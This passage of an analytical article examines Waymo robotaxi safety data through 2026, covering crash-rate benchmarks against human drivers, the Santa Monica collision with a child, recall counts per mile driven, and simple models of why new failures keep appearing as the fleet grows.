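The reporting correction explains the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but little of it in San Francisco. The most likely cause of the rest is geography. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time, while the IIHS researchers used an average for the wider urban area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but its best result depends heavily on this adjustment.

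The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark, but even in a deliberately harsh comparison, its injury rates are 47% to 63% lower than the IIHS human rates in each of the four cities. Waymo's rates include minor injuries that nobody would have reported, while the human rates include only those that police recorded.

Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, took a similar view of the method in comments that Waymo (2026) published. She said the consistency across cities "helps support the strength of the conclusions". She was particularly encouraged by the results at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes by June 2026, compared with an expected 404.

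Waymo's researchers have also used the method in a peer-reviewed paper. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes from 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found none in which Waymo had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers.

Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25 million miles of Waymo driving and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. To check whether newer cars with modern safety features explained the difference, the researchers also compared Waymo with only drivers of recent models. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

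### Who caused the crashes

The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the reports on all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them, the Waymo was not moving. In another seven, someone ran into the back of a moving Waymo. Altogether, 37 of the 45 crashes seemed mostly or entirely the fault of another road user.

Of the other eight crashes, three were sideswipes in tight spaces, where Waymo's software might have chosen a better position. In another three, a passenger leaving the Waymo opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. In one, a Waymo braked for a cat and several cars behind it collided. In the last, a Waymo's front left wheel came off in Austin at 1:14 a.m. on May 31.

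Software driving errors caused few of these crashes. Opening doors accounted for only three of the 45 crashes, but two of the seven that caused significant injuries. Waymo's cars play a warning to passengers when something is approaching, but riders may not notice it. Better driving would not prevent these door crashes, but stopping in better places might.

Waymo wrote the reports, so these judgements depend on its descriptions. Teoh and colleagues faced the same limitation and reached a similar result. They judged that Waymo was the main contributor, or might have been, in 10 of the 64 crashes.

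IIHS researchers found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the reduction may be due to chance, but there is no sign that robotaxis cause more rear-end crashes by braking when a human would not. Rear-end crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and their rate is only 48% lower than for human drivers.

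### Three serious crashes, and too few deaths to count

The 95% figure is based on three crashes, one in the Phoenix area and two in the Bay Area. The count was also three when Waymo reported a 92% reduction through December 2025. The cars then drove another 100 million miles without another such crash, while the number expected for human drivers rose from 38 to 58. That increase alone raised the reduction to 94%, the figure Trujillo cited in August, and then to 95%.

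The change is weak evidence that the cars became safer in 2026. At their earlier rate, they would have had about 1.8 serious crashes over that distance, and the chance of having none would have been about one in six. The count could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

Measures based on more crashes hardly changed between the two editions. The injury rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles, and the airbag rate rose from 0.28 to 0.29. These figures look closer to steady than improving, although Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, summed up the record as improving, "but there are caveats".

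Waymo had no serious crashes in three cities, a 100% reduction in each, but this is stronger evidence of safety in Los Angeles than in Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes in Los Angeles and about two in Atlanta, where a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

Deaths are even harder to compare. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. The IIHS data allow a rough one. Human drivers in the four cities were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles on surface streets, or about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three serious crashes in this data, a category that includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, apart from cases still marked unknown. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer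 fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, and one or fewer about 2% of the time.

One of the three may be a crash in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, another car then hit the motorcycle, and the rider died. Brad Templeton, a columnist and former adviser to Waymo, wrote that the company was "apparently not at fault", according to Understanding AI.

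Waymo's other evidence on deaths comes from a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo Driver. The Waymo Driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can test only situations that researchers know how to reproduce, and crashes between human drivers do not include the mistakes that only robotaxis make.

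### Average drivers, empty cars and Waymo's own data

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warned that a crash rate below the human average does not make a driverless car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are fair. A benchmark of careful drivers would shrink Waymo's advantage, but the human injury rate would have to fall by more than four fifths to match Waymo's.

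Critics also object that Waymo supplies the data. The law requires it to report crashes, and NHTSA can penalise a company that hides them. Crashes that injure someone or damage a car also tend to leave other records, such as insurance claims. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and it is the only company that does. But it would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold for its true injury rate to match the human benchmark, which is hard to believe when California separately collects mileage from it. Relying on company data is a more serious worry for the future of the industry. IIHS president David Harkey said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

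Waymo's injury figures look better partly because some of its cars are empty when they crash, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody aboard, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo reasonably points to its airbag figures, which also show an 82% reduction. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats cannot explain that reduction.

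However, empty miles increase the driving each trip requires. If a person switches from their own car to a robotaxi that drives an empty mile for every mile with a passenger, the total distance roughly doubles. An 82% reduction per mile then becomes a reduction of about 64% per trip.

In its reply about extra traffic, Waymo writes that total driving would have to grow by over 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. This is an arithmetic error that understates Waymo's case. If Waymo's cars crash one fifth as often per mile as human drivers, each human mile would have to be replaced by more than five Waymo miles, an increase of over 400%. The result is different for riders who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, because their rides add driving without replacing any.

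### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just let a passenger out in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

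The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote agent in Michigan called 911. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that, according to federal records, it was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

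Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, but the post doesn't give the model's inputs.

Koopman objects to the phrase "the same situation". He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted earlier to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues more generally that claims that a crash was unavoidable are unconvincing if they ignore how a good driver responds to the risks around them. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, asked Waymo to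 release the video so that people could see what the girl was doing before she appeared.

By Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had braked equally hard from the same point at 15 mph, the speed limit on the stretch it had just left, instead of 17 mph. Braking equally hard over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph.

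The same sum works for Waymo's imaginary human, who took off only 17² − 14² = 93 because of a slower reaction. From 10 mph, with 100 to lose, that driver would have been down to less than 3 mph, and would probably have stopped altogether, since a slower car also covers less ground while its driver reacts. (All this assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car, when a slower car would really have been somewhere else on the street.)

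Waymo's claim that its car reacted better than a person would have from 17 mph is compatible with Koopman's claim that 17 mph was too fast. The car had plenty of warning. It had just stopped at the school, and there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reported. But school zones have low speed limits because children do that.

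NHTSA opened an inquiry into the car's caution on January 28. It covers how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off times, whether the car kept to the speed limits, and what the car did after the collision. The NTSB published its preliminary findings on March 3. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

The collision is presumably one of the seven injury crashes involving pedestrians in Waymo's statistics. It would count the same if the car had hit her at 14 mph and still caused only minor injuries. The crash rate doesn't reflect how hard the car braked or whether 17 mph was too fast to approach.

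### Failures that add nothing to the crash rate

Waymo's published injury rate counts only collisions in which someone is hurt. It leaves out cases where a Waymo passes a stopped school bus, drives into floodwater, enters a closed freeway lane, blocks a street or delays an ambulance, unless they involve such a collision. If an excluded failure happens on a surface street, the miles driven still count, which lowers the rate very slightly.

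A Waymo can also contribute to harm without touching anything. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison, even if it had to report it to NHTSA. The crash would count if the driver hit the Waymo instead. The exclusion is sound because police records don't count untouched vehicles for human drivers either, but it matters more for a fleet whose typical mistake is to stop in the way.

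As with the closed-lane entries, a run of such failures without a collision is weak evidence of safety. If one illegal school bus pass in a thousand ended with a car hitting a child, Austin's 24 recorded passes would still have had about a 98% chance of injuring nobody. The danger would not show up in the crash rate until the cars had illegally passed school buses hundreds more times.

For the freeway failures, the published comparison offers no evidence in either direction, because it leaves freeways out.

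## Whether failures are growing faster than the driving

Waymo's recalls have become more frequent, but its cars also drove much further each year, and most of the increase disappears when recalls are counted per mile driven. The company filed two recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in the first eleven months of 2026. In August 2026 Martin cited more frequent recalls as one sign that edge cases were accumulating at Waymo.

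### Eight recalls since February 2024

The first six rows of the table come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, including *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) on a utility pole and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) on chains and gates. The last two rows come from Rivers and Claims Journal. Neither gives a number for the hand-signal recall.

| Filed | NHTSA number | Defect | Cars | Events cited |
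|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 16, 2024 | 24E-013 | Mispredicted the path of a pickup towed at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions |
| June 10, 2024 | 24E-049 | Could hit poles standing within the road | 672 | 1 collision |
| May 12, 2025 | 25E-034 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| December 10, 2025 | 25E084 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 13 passes, 12 of them ticketed |
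| May 6, 2026 | 26E026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 car in floodwater |
| June 12, 2026 | 26E035 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| November 19, 2026 | 26E086 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries |
| November 19, 2026 | – | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision |

Roads & Bridges and The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* both counted six Waymo recalls as of June 2026, and the filings support that count. Waymo labelled the pole recall R24-002, its second of 2024. *Waymo Llc Recalls Reported in 2025*, a page on a recall-tracking site, lists two recalls covering 4,279 vehicles for that year, which is the sum of the gate and school bus recalls.

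Hogan treats the November recalls, over closed lanes and hand signals, as one, which would make seven in all. But Waymo told reporters that it had filed two, so the total is eight. The June recall can also look like two because Waymo sent NHTSA an amended version on July 2, but it counts once. The total would be higher if a filing between July and mid-November went unnoticed, but the November press accounts mention none.

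The number of cars per recall rose tenfold only because the fleet grew. The column adds up to 22,033 recalled cars, about five times as many as Waymo has.

### Events per mile

The next table puts each event in the period when it happened, because a recall can come long after the failures it covers. Waymo filed the gate recall in May 2025, but the 16 collisions it covers happened between December 2022 and December 2024. The mileage in the last row is an estimate based on FutureSearch's weekly figures. The hand-signal collision has no public date, so its place in that row is a guess.

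| Period | Rider-only miles | Recalls filed | Events cited | Events per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | about 50 million | 2 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | about 121 million | 2 | 13 | 1.1 |
| January to June 2026 | about 100 million | 2 | 14 | 1.4 |
| July to November 2026 | roughly 110 million | 2 | 12 | 1.1 |

Recalls rose from two in 2025 to four in 2026, while the distance driven rose by about three quarters. At the 2025 rate per mile, Waymo would have filed about 3.5 recalls in 2026. These numbers are too small to show whether its record got slightly worse or stayed the same.

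The rate of cited events fell by about two thirds after 2024 and then stayed roughly level. Some of that fall may be real. All 19 early events were collisions, mostly with gates and chains. Of the 39 later events, the filings and Waymo's statements describe only the hand-signal case as a collision, and most of the others involve cars that drove where they should not have but hit nothing.

But the later rows are the least complete, because a filing includes only the events that Waymo has tied to the defect. By late January 2026, the Austin and Atlanta school districts had together counted 33 times that Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses, compared with 13 in Waymo's filing. Using the districts' count would more than double the 2025 rate.

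There is no public count of failures without a crash that could show whether they are growing faster than the driving. Companies must report crashes, and such a report prompted the federal inquiry into the Santa Monica collision, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But the school bus investigation began with a video on local television. If nobody had filmed that car, NHTSA might have learned of the problem much later. California's new notices of noncompliance could eventually provide a count for that state, but only of violations that an officer sees.

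Two other measures are more consistent over time, though neither measures exactly what is in question. Waymo's rate of injury crashes barely changed between the end of 2025 and June 2026. In California, remote staff helped stopped cars equally often per mile in the second and third quarters of 2026, so the number of these stops rose with the mileage. Most of the stops were presumably routine, but both measures suggest that problems grew about as fast as the driving. That is less serious than "piling up" implies, though less favorable to Waymo than Karp's claim that the rate was falling. Karp may have meant a narrower set of failures, but Waymo has not published the figures behind her claim.

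### How filing decisions shape the count

The number of recalls also depends on when Waymo and NHTSA decide that a problem warrants one. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo filed a recall 20 days later.

The recall over collisions with gates and chains took far longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo replied that it was already working on the problem, and later told the agency about nine more. Every car had the improved software by December 26, 2024, but Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until four months later, on May 1, 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The recall therefore counts towards 2025, although it doesn't reflect how the cars drove that year.

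Some of Waymo's most disruptive failures have not led to recalls. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic lights but did not file a recall. The collision with the child in Santa Monica has led to two investigations but no recall so far.

Waymo also has some choice in how it groups events into recalls, so the same events could have led to seven recalls or nine. In June it put the Phoenix and Bay Area work zone entries into one recall, although they may have had different causes. Five months later it filed separate recalls for closed lanes and hand signals.

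A company that files recalls readily will look worse by the number of recalls than one that waits. If Waymo became quicker to file in 2026, after NHTSA's inquiries into how its cars behaved around school buses and at emergency scenes, that number would have risen even if the cars had improved.

### Why the count rises when the cars get no worse

Suppose a failure happens once every 20 million miles. A fleet that drives one million miles a week will have it about every 20 weeks. At four million miles a week, it will happen every five weeks, and at six million, which Waymo had reached by late November 2026, about every three weeks. The cars fail no more often per mile, but a problem that used to make the news two or three times a year now does so more than once a month.

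Waymo's driving roughly tripled between the autumn of 2025 and November 2026, so it would have had to cut its failures per mile by about two-thirds to keep the weekly number of failures level.

Koopman makes the same argument about scale. He told Business Insider that a company with a hundred cars can no longer ignore problems that used to be too rare to matter, The Next Web reported in August. If each of a hundred robotaxis drives 1,000 miles a week, the fleet covers 100,000 miles a week. It would have a once-in-a-million-miles problem every ten weeks, which is often enough to notice, but a once-in-20-million-miles failure only about every four years. By 2026, Waymo had long been driving enough to notice the first kind of problem and was dealing with the second.

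Waymo does not dispute this part of Koopman's argument, which is arithmetic. He also argues, more contentiously, that companies have not been fixing problems as fast as they find them.

### Why new kinds of failure keep appearing

Growth also exposes failures that a smaller fleet never had. If a certain kind of failure strikes at random with a constant rate per mile, the chance that it has not yet happened after M miles is exp(−rate × M). The chance that it has happened at least once is 1 minus that. Adding up these chances over every possible kind gives the number a company should expect to have seen:

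expected kinds seen = sum over all kinds of [1 − exp(−rate × M)]

If there were 100 kinds of failure, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, about 39 would have appeared after 50 million miles and 86 after 200 million. After 400 million miles, close to what Waymo had driven by the end of November 2026, only about two would not have appeared. If all failures were equally rare, as in this example, Waymo would have found nearly all of them by then.

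Real failures are not equally rare, and that changes the result a great deal. The table adds 1,000 much rarer kinds, each occurring once in five billion miles. (Nobody knows the true numbers, so both groups are invented.)

| Miles driven | Seen from 100 kinds, each once in 100 million miles | Seen from 1,000 kinds, each once in 5 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 39 | 10 |
| 200 million | 86 | 39 |
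| 400 million | 98 | 77 |

Between 200 and 400 million miles, the fleet encounters 12 new kinds of surprise from the more common group and 38 from the rarer group. By then, most surprises are of kinds that almost never happen, and the fleet has yet to encounter more than 900 of those kinds.

If Waymo fixed every kind of failure perfectly after its first appearance, this fleet would still encounter new kinds. At 50 million total miles and one million miles a week, it would encounter about 0.8 new kinds a week, or 0.8 per million miles. At 400 million total miles and six million miles a week, it would encounter 1.2 a week, but only 0.2 per million miles. The failure rate would have fallen by three quarters while the number of new failures in the news rose by half, so Karp and Martin could both be right even if Waymo never repeated a mistake.

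Expansion also adds new kinds of failure, which driving elsewhere does little to reveal. The Next Web pointed out in June that freeway construction zones are common on American roads. They were new to Waymo's public service, which had started using freeways seven months earlier. For a failure that can happen only on a freeway, M in the formula is the number of freeway miles and excludes the hundreds of millions of miles on city streets. Likewise, for a failure that can happen only in snow, as in Denver, M is the number of miles driven in snow.

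Waymo's own software releases can also add new kinds of failure, as one did in 2025 with the school bus fault.

Even a restriction on where robotaxis can drive can create a new problem. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the police direct it onto a detour that leads to a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. Waymo did not have this problem in its freeway markets until November. He expects the company to solve such cases "recall by recall", as human drivers do when they learn. A fleet that drives six million miles a week encounters far more of them than a human learner does in a lifetime.

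### Why one closure catches several cars

The formula above treats failures as independent, but cars that share software tend to fail together, as Waymo's did with the towed pickup and at the freeway work zones.

If 20 human drivers pass each of 1,000 lane closures, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering the closed lane, about 20 cars will do so, nearly all at different closures. If the cars instead share software that misreads one closure in a thousand, about 20 will still enter a closed lane, but all at the same closure. The average is the same, but the second case is more dangerous for the road crew there and would draw much more news coverage.

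Waymo's fleet is probably somewhere in between, because traffic and light change from minute to minute. The company has not said how many of its cars handled the same closures correctly.

Adding cars to a city enlarges these groups. The number of closed ramps in Phoenix doesn't depend on how many robotaxis Waymo runs there, but with twice as many cars, roughly twice as many arrive at each ramp before someone notices the problem.

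Grouping also makes the counts less reliable. If the 13 work zone entries in the spring of 2026 had been independent, the random variation would be about 3.6 in either direction, the square root of 13. But they happened on three days, in groups of one, five and seven. Treating each day as one episode gives a variation of about 8.7, the square root of 1² + 5² + 7². The rate could have halved or doubled by the autumn, and comparing the 13 spring entries with the 11 later ones would not reliably show it.

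Shared software also lets Waymo correct the whole fleet with one update, which is central to its answer to Koopman.

### Whether the fixes keep up

Waymo made its case in Thirumalai's article of August 26, 2026. Besides simulating rare events, the company uses a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, to look for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic checks for danger, traffic violations and uncomfortable braking. Thirumalai writes that without it the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", but Waymo builds and tunes both systems.

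If this process works as described, a failure should rarely return after a repair. For each filing, the table gives the time from the first event until every car had the repair, and what happened next.

| Failure | Time to repair the whole fleet | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 32 days | No later recall |
| Utility pole | 16 days | No later recall |
| Chains and gates | Just over 2 years | No later recall |
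| School buses | 56 days | More violations; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Floodwater | Restrictions the same day; no final remedy on record | More cars stuck in Atlanta a month later |
| Freeway work zones | 79 days | 11 more entries into closed lanes |
| Hand signals | Unknown; finished November 6, 2026 | Too early to tell |

The process worked best in the case of the pole. The collision required four conditions at once: the pole stood within the road without a hard edge around it on the map, the software rated it as unlikely to cause much damage, it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. Waymo updated the software and added hard edges to its maps where poles needed them. Because poles don't move, the map protects the cars even if their perception system makes the same mistake again.

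A map can't do that for a school bus, a flash flood or a row of cones put out for one night. The software has to recognise them each time, in arrangements that differ from the last incident. All three failures that came back are of this kind. The towed pickup is a partial exception, because no map would have shown it either and that failure didn't come back, but angled towing is so rare that the repair may hardly have been tested.

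Another limit is that simulation is probably much better at stopping a known mistake from returning in the same form than at revealing one that nobody has thought of. Thirumalai used a police officer directing traffic at a collision as his example of a scene that Waymo's newer AI models help its cars understand. Less than three months later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because a car could lose track of an officer's hand signal. Now that Waymo knows about the fault, it can simulate thousands of cases in which an officer disappears behind a bus.

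Koopman said in August that the companies "haven't been able to fix" problems such as floods and construction zones. The evidence didn't yet support him on construction zones, because Waymo's June repair had no known failures at that point. Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes in October and November, which proved him right. His claim looks weaker for school buses, because Waymo seems to have solved that problem in Austin, though it took about six months from the first known event rather than the eight weeks suggested in its filing.

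His question about whether repairs keep pace can be put as a formula from the study of queues:

unresolved failures at any time = new failures per month × months needed to fix each one

Waymo's 2026 recalls cover three new problems in eleven months: floods, closed freeway lanes and hand signals. If each takes six months to fix properly, as the school bus problem did, one or two should be unresolved at any time. In early December there were two, floods and closed lanes. If new problems arrived twice as fast, Waymo would have to fix each one in three months to keep that number from growing.
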